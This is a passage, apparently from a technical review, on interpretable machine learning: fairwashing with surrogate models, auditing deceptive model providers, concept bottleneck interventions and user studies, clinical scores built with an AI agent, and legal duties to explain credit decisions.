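| Surrogate that misses 500 refusals of women | 200 | 300 | 2 points | 100% | 90% |
| Surrogate that misses 300 refusals of women and adds 300 of men | 500 | 500 | 0 | 94% | 94% |

The last surrogate shows none of the black box's gap between men and women, although it agrees with the black box equally often for both groups. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the surrogate's gap differs from the black box's by the difference between the two groups' average errors, where errors in one direction count as positive and errors in the other as negative. An auditor therefore needs to know the direction of the errors as well as their number.

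A surrogate can understate the gap in refusal rates between two groups without anyone intending it. *Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) shows that this happens when an imperfect surrogate has the same error rates in both groups. If the surrogate reproduces a share T of the black box's refusals and refuses a share F of the people the black box approved, its gap is T − F times the original. The surrogate that misses half the refusals in each group has T = 0.5 and F = 0, so its gap is 6 points instead of 12.

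A company could also deliberately choose a surrogate that makes its black box look fairer than it is. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) named this practice and searched for short rule lists that agreed with an unfair black box but had a smaller gap between groups. On income data, one list agreed with the black box on 90.8% of people and had a gap of 5.8 points, compared with the black box's 13. On data about reoffending, the gap fell from 17 points to 8, but agreement was only 74.8%.

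*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) is a follow-up that covered more datasets and definitions of fairness. Logistic regression surrogates that were at most half as unfair as the black box still agreed with it on more than 81% of people in the reoffending data and more than 90% in the other three datasets. Fidelity was similar for people not used to build the surrogates, and often for other black boxes trained on the same task. High fidelity on new data therefore does not rule out fairwashing. The paper suggests calculating how widely unfairness varies among all surrogates above a given fidelity. If the range is wide, the fairness of any one surrogate is weak evidence of the black box's fairness.

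Lakkaraju and Bastani tested whether such surrogates change people's trust in a model. They built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, which law students had unanimously said it should not use. They showed 41 of the students either the model or one of three surrogates for it, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Fidelity | Share who trusted the model |
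|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate with race and gender | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate without race and gender | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate without race and gender, but with past jail terms and missed court dates | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, but the differences are large. The students had read a warning that the explanations were only correlational. Of six other students who could ask how the model treated each race and gender, only one trusted it.

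Shamsabadi and colleagues propose detecting fairwashing by comparing T and F between groups and flagging any surrogate for which they differ too much. On the reoffending data, halving the gap of one type of surrogate quadrupled their measure of this difference. Someone who knows the test can try to stay below its threshold. With a loose threshold, a surrogate could hide a 21.4-point gap completely, but when the threshold was halved, the fairest surrogate that escaped detection still showed a gap of 10.7 points. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that some difference between groups is inevitable whenever a surrogate is imperfect. A flag is therefore a reason to investigate and doesn't prove bad faith.

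### What an auditor needs

An auditor who can query the black box can fit a surrogate independently instead of accepting the company's. But the company may give the auditor different answers from those it gives customers. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) calculate that in an audit of 200 men and 200 women, two altered answers can hide a one-point gap in approval rates, because each changes one group's rate by half a point. An auditor who already knows the true answers to five of the 400 queries has only about a 2.5% chance of catching either alteration.

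Their remedy is to have the company answer a much larger set of queries, from which the auditor uses cryptography to retrieve some answers without revealing which. The company would then have to falsify many more answers to be confident of passing. In their experiments, the chance of detection often roughly doubled, but it stayed very low where one group was small. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) shows that an auditor's own labelled data can also limit how much unfairness a company can conceal, provided the company doesn't know those data.

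The test cases should be ones that weren't used to build the surrogate, and they should resemble the people the black box is now used on. They also need to include enough of the decisions that matter in each group. If the test set has only 50 women whose applications were refused by the black box, and the surrogate reproduces 90% of those refusals, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way.

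Finally, the auditor should change inputs and compare how the two models' outputs change. Changing only a defendant's recorded race would alter some of the bail model's decisions, but none of the decisions of a surrogate that doesn't use race. This test exposes the misleading surrogates that agreed with the bail model on 97% to 98% of cases. It doesn't detect a black box that uses a stand-in for race, such as postcode, so the auditor also has to compare the black box's decisions across groups.

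## Whether people make better decisions by seeing and correcting concepts

Koh and colleagues tested corrections with a simulated expert who was always right. A real person has to notice that a concept is wrong, know the right value, and then decide whether to accept the new prediction. People can fail at any of these steps, and even an accurate correction doesn't always improve the prediction.

### Choosing which concepts to ask about

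Few people would check all 112 concepts of the bird model, so the order in which they check them matters. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) compared several ways of choosing that order. Halving the error rate took 43 corrections in random order, but only 12 when starting with the concepts whose probabilities were closest to 50%.

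On photographs of skin disease, the best rule estimated how much an answer would change the prediction, though its lead over random order was smaller. It gives concept i the score

s_i = (1 − ĉ_i) D_KL(ŷ₀ ‖ ŷ) + ĉ_i D_KL(ŷ₁ ‖ ŷ),

where ĉ_i is the extractor's probability for the concept, ŷ is the current prediction, and ŷ₀ and ŷ₁ are the predictions after setting the concept to 0 or 1. D_KL measures how much two predictions differ.

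The two rules can select different concepts. Suppose the email filter's extractor gives probabilities of 0.5 for a demand for quick action, 0.7 for a mismatched address and 0.05 for earlier contact. With the head's usual weights, the probability of fraud is 59%. The demand is the most uncertain concept, but an answer about it would change this probability by 17 points on average. The average change for the address would be 23 points, because that concept has a larger weight.

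*Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* combines uncertainty and influence with the cost of asking:

score = α × uncertainty + β × influence − γ × cost.

Cost matters because almost anyone can see a medical device on a chest X-ray, while other signs need a radiologist. With five questions per image, this rule improved performance by 5–10% over competing methods on birds, chest X-rays and knee X-rays. However, it measures influence by comparing the current prediction with the average prediction after an answer, so possible rises and falls can cancel out. In the email example, the address would get an influence of almost zero.

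A birdwatcher would also rather answer one question about wing colour than a separate yes/no question for every colour. The 112 bird concepts form 28 such groups. When Shin and colleagues corrected whole groups, they halved the error after 11 groups in random order and after 7 when they started with the most uncertain. Ordering by uncertainty therefore saved less work than it did with single concepts. In all these tests, the answers came from the dataset.

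### Accurate corrections that don't help

Most CBMs treat each correction separately. If a user confirms that a bird's back is black, the model's prediction for the nape's colour stays the same, even though the two usually match. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues, 2025) lists this assumption of independence as a limitation of its method, and cites other models that pass a correction on to related concepts.

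Leakage causes a worse problem, called leakage poisoning, when inputs differ from the training data. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) studies CBMs that represent each concept with a list of numbers instead of one value, which lets the model use information that the named concepts leave out. When a user marks a concept as present, the model switches to its "present" list, but it still computes that list from the image. If the image is noisy, the head receives numbers unlike any it was trained on, no matter how many concepts the user corrects.

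An ordinary CBM doesn't have this problem, because a correction replaces the concept's value with a constant such as 1. Once a user has corrected every concept, the image no longer affects the prediction, so accuracy is the same for clean and noisy photographs. But with a quarter of the bird concepts, an ordinary CBM identified 56.5% of clean photographs correctly, compared with 74.4% for a model that used lists.

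The team's remedy, MixCEM, splits each list into a fixed part c̄ and a part r(x) that depends on the image. It combines them as

c̄ + (1 − H(p̂)) r(x),

where p̂ is the concept's predicted probability and H is its entropy in bits. At a probability of 0.5, H is 1 and the image-dependent part disappears. At 0.9, about 53% of it remains. MixCEM matched the list-based model on clean photographs (74.5%) and benefited much more from corrections on noisy ones. Noise still did a lot of damage. With 5% of pixels corrupted, its accuracy before any corrections was 29.7%. The design also depends on the extractor being unsure about unfamiliar images, since a confidently wrong extractor would let the misleading information through. And nobody can correct a concept that the noise has made unrecognisable.

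Corrections can also fail when CLIP supplies the concept values, because so many concepts get similar scores that changing one makes little difference. *Chat-CBM* (He, Zhu et al., 2025) replaced the linear head with a large language model that reads the names of the detected concepts, so users can correct it in ordinary sentences. In one example, the model mistook a crested auklet for a rhinoceros auklet until the user mentioned a forward-curving feather on the bird's head, which was not among the detected concepts. Even without corrections, accuracy on birds rose from 75.2% to 81.5%. However, the head is now a black box, so nobody can calculate a correction's effect beforehand.

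### When the person is wrong

Users make mistakes too, so a model should defer to a user only when the user is more likely to be right. Pugnana and colleagues train a model to decide whether to defer, separately for each concept and for the final prediction. If the model answers, the penalty is 1 when it is wrong. If it defers, the penalty is a fixed amount λ, plus 1 when the user is wrong. The model should therefore defer whenever its chance of error exceeds the user's by more than λ. If the model would be wrong 30% of the time and the user 20%, it should defer at λ = 0.05 but not at λ = 0.15.

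One test used the bird photographs and simulated people, whose errors about concepts reflected how unsure the original crowdworkers had been. For one sparrow partly hidden by grass, the model selected only five of the 112 concepts for a simulated person to label. It identified the species correctly with those labels and incorrectly without them. Over the whole test set, however, a model that could get concept labels did no better than one that could get only species labels, because the simulated people got too many concepts wrong.

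### A study with 705 people

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole et al., 2026) reports the largest test with real users. In it, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and another 342 judged which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Each person classified ten items without feedback. The items were chosen so that the model classified eight correctly and two incorrectly.

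Each participant was assigned one of four levels of support. Some worked unaided, and some saw only the model's answer. Others also saw which of six concepts the model had detected. The last group could also click on a concept to reverse it and see whether the answer changed.

| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
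| Answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |
| *Model on its own* | *80%* | *80%* |

On emails, people did better with any of the three kinds of support than without help, and the differences between the three were small enough to be due to chance. On birds, only the two groups that saw concepts did clearly better than the unaided group, but they didn't do clearly better than the group that saw only the label. Showing concepts therefore had no demonstrated advantage over showing only the label in either task as a whole. People who saw concepts were only two or three points more accurate than the model would have been on its own.

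Concepts did help with some items. When the model was wrong about an email, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer. Explanations are supposed to expose this kind of error. In the bird task, the clear improvements over working unaided were on photographs the model had classified correctly.

More than a third of the people who could change concepts never did (36% on emails and 35% on birds). The others mostly changed concepts that were wrong. On birds, people reversed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the correct ones. On emails, they reversed 22% and 9%, respectively, and changing a concept did not make people more accurate.

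In the bird task, people who changed at least one concept were 86% accurate, significantly better than the 79% for people who saw only the answer (p = 0.049). But they chose to make changes, so they may have been more careful to begin with, while the comparison group still included its careless members. Bogani and colleagues reply that excluding inactive people made no comparable difference in the email task. This is somewhat reassuring, but extra care may help more with unfamiliar birds.

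The bird study excluded 38% of the people it recruited, mostly for failing attention checks, and two thirds of those failures were in the unaided group. The unaided people who remained were probably unusually attentive, which would make the support look less useful than it was.

The researchers conclude that CBMs are more likely to help when three conditions hold:

- people are unsure of the answer themselves;
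- the concepts are objective and easy to recognise;
- people actually interact with the concepts.

These conditions are plausible, but the study can't separate the first two, because the bird task was both less familiar and more objective than the email task. Other faults in the email concepts may explain the email result just as well as their subjectivity does. The extractor learned one concept from labels for "curiosity", but people saw it under the name "update notification". The extractor also detected only 7% of the emails that asked the reader to open an attachment.

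Seeing or changing concepts had no significant effect on overall trust in the model. However, people who changed concepts agreed less strongly that the system could outperform a novice than people who saw only its answer. Their median rating on a seven-point scale was 3.5 instead of 4 for emails, and 4 instead of 5 for birds. Their lower ratings may be reasonable, since they had seen the model get concepts wrong. People who could change the bird concepts were also more confident in their own answers than people who worked unaided.

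An exploratory analysis of the bird data suggests that wrong concepts can also do harm. People who saw fixed concepts were more likely to reject the model's correct answers when more of the concepts were wrong. This didn't happen among people who could change the concepts. The effect was small and uncertain.

### Dermatologists, card players and long lists

When people with expertise in dermatology corrected a model's concepts, the concept values mostly became more accurate, but the model's predictions did not. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, asked 12 such people to distinguish melanoma from a harmless growth in ten photographs each. The model was right about 70% of these photographs. Seven of the 12 people made a total of 93 changes to the concepts, only 14 of which altered the model's prediction.

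The experts were right 78.3% of the time, with almost no difference between those who changed concepts (78.6%) and those who didn't (78.0%). None of them worked without the model, so the study can't show whether the model helped. When experts left the concepts alone, they agreed with the model 82% of the time, which Furby and colleagues interpret as too much trust. When experts changed concepts, they agreed with the model's original prediction 66% of the time. Furby and colleagues suggest that changing concepts helped experts judge how reliable the model was, but the experts may have changed concepts because they already disagreed with it.

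In a second experiment, 104 people without special training played blackjack with a model's advice. Seeing the concepts behind the advice, such as the total value of their cards, improved their moves. Being able to change the concepts did not significantly improve their moves further. With 13 people in each group, a modest benefit would have been easy to miss.

Corrections can work well when the user is the authority on the right value. Furby and colleagues cite a system that recommends documents using concepts that describe a person's interests. Editing those concepts improved its recommendations by 20–47%. Users know their own interests, but a dermatologist may be unsure whether a lesion has a particular feature.

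Long lists of concepts make recognition harder. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022), 125 people saw photographs of scenes, along with either example images or lists of concepts to look for, and then guessed which of four classes a model had predicted.

| Explanation | Concepts recognised, of those present | Median time per photograph | Correct guesses |
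|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Ten example images | | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

Even with eight concepts, people missed more than a quarter of those present, far from the perfect correction that simulations assume. The concepts were barely more useful for guessing the model's output than example images, which took less time. When asked how many concepts they preferred to see, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. Bogani and colleagues limited their models to six concepts partly because of this study.

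### Correcting a language model's missed emergencies

Changing a concept inside a language model is less predictable than changing one that feeds a linear head, because the change has to affect a whole written answer. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, March 2026) tested whether such changes could correct dangerous medical mistakes. It used 400 cases, half of them vignettes written by a physician and half real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Physicians judged that 144 of the cases described a hazard, such as a severe allergic reaction or an overdose.

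Steerling-8B, the language model with a built-in concept layer, recognised only 51 of the 144 hazards. The team picked the 20 concepts most closely associated with each kind of hazard and set them to various strengths. In the physician-written cases, the best setting, which oddly switched the hazard concepts off, corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards (20%) but lost 25 of 47 correct detections (53%). Switching off random concepts corrected 26 misses and lost 29 correct detections, a statistically indistinguishable result.

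Basu and colleagues think the changes had so little specific effect because the named concepts contributed almost nothing to these answers. More than 99.9% of concept activations were below 0.01. Chance may explain many of the answers that did change. The baseline answers came from random sampling, and Steerling detected 36% of the physician-written hazards. If each new answer were an independent draw with the same odds, rerunning the model would correct 36% of its misses and turn 64% of its correct detections into misses.

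The team also tested Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary language model from Alibaba, which recognised 65 of the 144 hazards. A linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. The researchers conclude that the model encodes nearly all the information it needs but often fails to use it.

This comparison probably overstates the gap. Most of the hazards were in the physician-written cases, so a probe that could only distinguish those cases from real messages would score about 0.83. The program that classified Qwen's answers also missed many warnings, such as advice to contact the patient's doctor. An improved version raised the measured share of hazards Qwen recognised from 45% to 73%.

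Changing Qwen's internal features did little to close the gap. The team trained an SAE on the 400 cases and found 3,695 features associated with hazards, but strengthening the top 20 corrected no misses and lost no correct detections. This was a weak test of SAEs, because the training set was tiny and about 1,455 features were active at each token. The most successful method added a direction calculated from the difference between detected and missed hazards. At its highest strength, it corrected 19 of 79 misses and lost 4 of 65 correct detections. Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe as a separate monitor that flags cases for a person to review, which would not require changing the language model's answer.

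## Using such predictors to oversee high-stakes decisions

Overseeing a system that helps decide who gets a brain scan or a loan takes more than reviewing flagged cases to catch individual mistakes. The overseer also has to give reasons to the person affected, find errors that recur across many cases, reconsider a case when someone contests it, and change the rule when it proves wrong. A readable model can help with all four tasks if it makes the decisions itself, but a surrogate is much less useful for the last two.

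| Task | Readable model that makes the decisions | Surrogate beside a black box |
|---|---|---|
| Give reasons | Its terms are the actual calculation, though a concept value may be wrong | Its terms may differ from the black box's reasons |
| Find recurring errors | Staff can inspect each weight and check concept values against records | It suggests where to look, but staff must then test the black box |
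| Reconsider a case | Staff can correct a concept and recompute the decision | Correcting the surrogate leaves the decision unchanged |
| Change the rule | Staff can edit or refit the head, then retest it | The developer has to retrain the black box or add a rule on top |

### Building a clinical score with an AI agent

Doctors already use short scores that they can add up at the bedside, but developing one usually takes months of meetings between clinicians and data scientists. *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes HACHI, which gives much of this work to an AI agent. The agent searches for yes/no questions much as BC-LLM does, an earlier method from several of the same researchers, replacing them one at a time. But it keeps a new question only if AUROC on validation notes improves, whereas BC-LLM sometimes accepts a worse one.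 HACHI produces a single short logistic regression rather than an average of many models.

After each run, clinicians and data scientists review the questions, the weights, the answers for individual patients and the wrong predictions. They then change the agent's instructions, the data or the code and start another run. The team's review took one to two hours per round.

The first task was to predict which children with head injuries would receive a diagnosis of traumatic brain injury. CT scans find these injuries, but their radiation can cause cancer, so emergency doctors use a rule called PECARN to decide whom to scan. The team, which included one paediatric emergency doctor, asked for a five-question model. They started with 400 children who had the diagnosis and 400 who didn't, from two campuses of one hospital.

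| Round | AUROC | What the team noticed | What they changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | One question asked whether the note mentioned a coma score, and another whether it mentioned a brain bleed | Questions had to describe the patient, and children with earlier scan results left the data |
| 2 | 0.90 | A normal coma score in a child of two or over raised the predicted risk | A question's weight had to have the sign the language model expected |
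| 3 | 0.90 | AUROC was 0.93 at the Oakland campus but 0.71 at Mission Bay | The two campuses counted equally in training |
| 4 | 0.91 | AUROC was 0.93 at Oakland and 0.80 at Mission Bay | |

The first round is the best argument here for a readable model. Staff usually learn of a brain bleed from a scan, so the question revealed the diagnosis. The team found that many children had arrived from other hospitals already diagnosed, and it removed those with earlier results, leaving 304 cases. The faulty model had the highest AUROC of the four, so someone comparing AUROC alone would have chosen it.

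The remedy in the second round is less convincing. An unexpected sign can come from correlated questions or faulty data, and a filter that rejects such signs also removes a warning of either problem.

In the final model, loss of consciousness has a weight of 1.58, which multiplies the odds of a brain injury by almost five. Altered mental status has a weight of 0.73, headache 0.25, head trauma 0.08 and a normal gait −0.22. Since 95% of the notes mention head trauma, that question barely helps to distinguish between patients.

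PECARN's AUROC on the same notes was 0.75. A model built from a one-off list of candidate factors, without any review, reached 0.88. With thresholds set to catch about 90% of injuries, the final HACHI model correctly cleared 81% of uninjured children and PECARN cleared 56%. But at these thresholds PECARN would also miss fewer injuries, 58 out of 1,000 injured children compared with 94 for HACHI. The 95% intervals for the shares of uninjured children cleared also overlap.

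PECARN is designed to find clinically important injuries from a bedside examination. In this comparison, a language model filled it in from notes, and the outcome to predict was any diagnosed brain injury. The comparison therefore doesn't show that doctors should abandon PECARN.

The second task was to predict acute kidney injury within seven days of general surgery. The team, which included an anaesthetist, used notes written before 1,600 operations, half of them followed by kidney injury, and asked the agent for ten questions. The first model had an AUROC of only 0.60. The team noticed that the standard instructions had limited the agent to patient characteristics, although the type of surgery often matters more. Adding the type of surgery raised AUROC to 0.70.

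They also worried that two doctors could answer vague questions differently, so they required each question to include examples, such as "anticipated blood loss > 500mL" for major surgery. AUROC rose to 0.73, compared with 0.64 to 0.66 for an existing kidney-injury index.

On operations from a later period, the three rounds scored 0.61, 0.77 and 0.76, and the existing index scored 0.67. The gain from adding surgery therefore persisted in the later data. The more precise wording brought no further gain there, though it may still make doctors' answers more consistent.

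These results are promising, but they provide little evidence about whether the score would work at other hospitals. Both campuses belong to one institution and contributed training data, and all the tests used past records. Feng and colleagues also suggest that clinicians could answer the final questions at the bedside without a language model. Because the weights were fitted to a language model's answers from notes, a hospital would need to test the score again with its clinicians' answers.

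### Concepts inside clinical language models

A hospital may prefer to keep its neural network and restrict what it can use. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (Mu and Chen, 2026) uses SAE features to restrict a network in this way. The task is to predict death within 30 days of leaving hospital, using discharge notes from 49,832 admissions, about 1,830 of which were followed by a death in that period. A network can learn to rely on templates, separators and other formatting that happens to correlate with death in one hospital's records.

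Their method, CAST, trains an SAE on one layer of a clinical language model. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, reads the ten passages that most activate each feature, then describes the feature and classifies it. CAST suppresses a feature only if three separate runs all call it an artefact of formatting or anonymisation, unrelated to mortality. If h holds the layer's activations at one token, the layers above receive

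h − Σ z_j d_j,

where the sum covers the suppressed features, z_j is a feature's value and d_j its direction. Fine-tuning then trains only the layers above.

In the best setting for ClinicalBERT, a small medical language model, CAST raised AUROC from 0.832 with ordinary fine-tuning to 0.858. Deleting the artefacts from the text beforehand did nearly as well, at 0.855. For a second network that reads longer notes, CAST raised AUROC from 0.867 to 0.874 in one setting but lowered it slightly in three others.

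CAST also estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction by multiplying the feature's value by the score's sensitivity to that feature's direction. On 30 notes, the resulting rankings correlated at 0.976 with the effects of removing each feature. This is better evidence about the network than a surrogate's weights would be. Palliative care and worsening lung disease raised the predicted risk, and walking without help lowered it.

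The feature names are less certain, because three runs of one labelling model can produce the same wrong label and no clinician checked the labels. One of the strongest features in the published list is called "discharge mentions", which looks like the kind of documentation habit that CAST is supposed to suppress. The data come from a single institution, so the study doesn't test whether suppression helps at a new hospital. The predictor is still a neural network, and whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct passes through unnamed.

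*SHIFAMIND* (Sved and Lu, 2026) uses concepts to assign diagnosis codes, which hospitals need for billing and statistics. The model chooses among 50 codes and displays 160 concepts, such as fever and insulin. Its macro F1 score was 0.712, about the same as the best black box (0.711) and far above an ordinary concept bottleneck model (0.164).

The concept values that clinicians see come from a separate head, and the diagnosis doesn't depend on them, so changing "fever" from yes to no would change nothing else. The diagnosis uses 768 numbers computed by 160 attention queries, each of which starts from a concept's name. Nothing in training forces a query to keep tracking that concept, and Sved and Lu say they have not validated the queries as concept detectors.

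They also hid the words for relevant concepts in 917 correctly coded cases. The probability of the right code fell by 0.134 on average, compared with 0.020 for the patient's other codes. The model therefore responds to relevant words, but so would a good black box. For oversight, its displayed concepts are closer to a surrogate, which approximates how a model predicts, than to a bottleneck, which the prediction has to pass through.

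### Legal duties to explain

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have required US lenders that refuse credit to either state their specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough. According to the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain why a factor counted against someone.

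The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. A case from Austria clarified this right. According to the legal blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, although her credit score was good.

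According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the ruling, the company must describe to such a customer the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that she can understand which of her personal data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm alone is not a sufficient explanation. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

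The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk, including most that assess people's credit. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed some of these duties.

| Rule | What it requires | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision | Applies |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The system must be transparent enough for its users to interpret and use the output properly | Applies from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to products such as medical devices |
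| AI Act, Article 14 | People overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, resist over-reliance on it, and override or stop it | Same dates as Article 13 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A person significantly affected can obtain an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Formally applies since 2 August 2026, but its practical effect is unclear |

The amendment to the EU AI Act did not postpone Article 86. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a law firm's summary, confirms that duties the amendment doesn't mention keep their original dates. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. The amended Act also exempts systems already in use by then unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August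 2030 in any case.

Article 86 may also add little to the GDPR. A recital in the Act limits the right to cases where EU law doesn't already provide it, so the right's practical impact is likely to be limited, according to an article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme. Article 86 could matter most where a person makes the final decision with a system's help, since the GDPR right concerns automated decisions.

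Enforcement is not fully in place either. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, which reviewed progress after the amendment, found that only a few member states had notified the Commission of their official contact points.

Reasons from a surrogate fit these duties poorly. A US lender has to name the factors it scored, and a European lender has to describe the procedure it applied, but a surrogate is a different procedure. In the earlier lending example, the surrogate would have approved 500 applicants, half of those whose refusals it was supposed to explain. A lender could still use a surrogate to find possible reasons, then test them by changing the applicant's data and rerunning the black box. The same test shows what would have changed the result.

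When a sparse head makes the decision, its weights show the calculation behind it, but a page of weights may be no more intelligible to a customer than any other algorithm. If an LLM labelled the features, the lender has to explain those labels too. "Irregular income", for example, is a language model's judgment about a bank statement, so the lender has to show which entries led to it and let the applicant dispute them. Clear terms are only a first step towards meeting Article 14, since user studies found that many people never change a concept and often miss wrong ones.

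### A refusal letter

Suppose a lender uses a language model to answer five yes/no questions about an applicant's bank statements. A linear head with an intercept of −3.0 then predicts the risk of default from the answers, and the lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 20%.

The lender could rank the reasons for a refusal by comparing the applicant with the average of all applicants, one of the comparisons that the commentary on Regulation B accepts. Each feature's contribution to the refusal is then w(x − x̄), where w is the feature's weight, x is the applicant's value and x̄ is the average value. This is better than multiplying each weight by the applicant's value, which would leave out helpful features the applicant lacks because their contribution would be zero.

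| Feature | w | x | x̄ | w × x | w(x − x̄) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income is irregular | +1.2 | 1 | 0.10 | +1.2 | +1.08 |
| Debt payments exceed 40% of income | +0.9 | 1 | 0.20 | +0.9 | +0.72 |
| Account open for more than two years | −0.8 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | +0.60 |
| Overdrawn last month | +0.5 | 1 | 0.40 | +0.5 | +0.30 |
| Missed a payment in the past year | +1.5 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 | −0.09 |

Her score is −3.0 + 1.2 + 0.9 + 0.5 = −0.4, which gives a default risk of 40%. The lender writes, "We refused your application mainly because your income is irregular, your debt payments exceed 40% of your income, and you have had your account for less than two years." Ranking the reasons by w × x would have put the overdraft third and left out the age of the account.

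The main reason in the letter is false, even though the letter is specific and its reasons match the head's arithmetic. The applicant is an agency nurse who earns the same amount every month from four hospitals. The feature for irregular income is mislabelled, because the language model outputs "yes" to that question whenever wages come from several payers.

Correcting that answer makes her score −1.6 and her risk 17%, so the lender would have approved her. No other single change would have been enough; reducing her debt payments, for example, would have left her risk at 21%. If she follows the letter, she will therefore try to solve a problem she doesn't have. An auditor who compared the letter with the head would miss the error, because it is in the extractor. Only someone who checked the bank statements would find it.

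Correcting this one case doesn't repair the system. The head learned the weight of 1.2 from a feature that actually detected several payers, so that weight may be wrong for people whose income is truly irregular. The lender should fix the question, have the language model answer it again for all the training records, and refit the head. It also needs to find earlier applicants who received the same false reason.

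### A checklist for reviewers

Before approving a system, a reviewer can work through these steps:

1. Change a concept by hand and confirm that the decision score moves by the amount its weight implies. If nothing moves, the displayed concepts don't drive the decision.
2. Read every question for anything that gives away the outcome, or that describes how staff keep records and not the person.
3. Have people who didn't build the system answer the questions for a sample of recent cases, taking "yes" and "no" answers separately and covering each important group. Finding no errors in 100 "yes" answers still leaves an error rate of up to about 3% plausible.
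4. Compare the system with the existing rule and the best black box at the threshold that staff will use. Count the people each one would wrongly refuse or miss, at every site and in a later period.
5. Generate letters for a sample of refusals, and have someone check each reason against the original documents without seeing the score.
6. Watch the intended users work with cases that contain wrong concepts. They need enough time to check, and the authority to overrule the system.
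7. Record the exact versions of the extractor, labelling model, questions, weights and threshold, so that staff can reproduce any decision later.

Once the system is in use, the reviewer's work continues:

1. Track how often each concept is present. If 10% of 2,000 monthly applicants normally have irregular income, chance alone will usually keep the figure between about 8.7% and 11.3%, so 14% needs an explanation.
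2. Rerun the extractor every month on a fixed set of old records. If its answers have changed, the extractor has changed. If they haven't, a shift in the monthly figures probably comes from the applicants or their documents.
3. Compare predictions with outcomes as these become known. A lender sees repayments only from people it approved, so this check can't reveal good customers among those it refused.
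4. Count corrections and successful appeals by concept, and repeat the human check on a random sample that includes people who didn't complain.
5. Before changing the labelling model or the wording of a question, run the old and new versions on the same records. Count the decisions that change, and also the letters whose main reason changes while the decision stays the same. Refit the head if necessary, then repeat the approval tests.
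6. Agree in advance which results will suspend the system, who can suspend it, and how staff will decide cases in the meantime.
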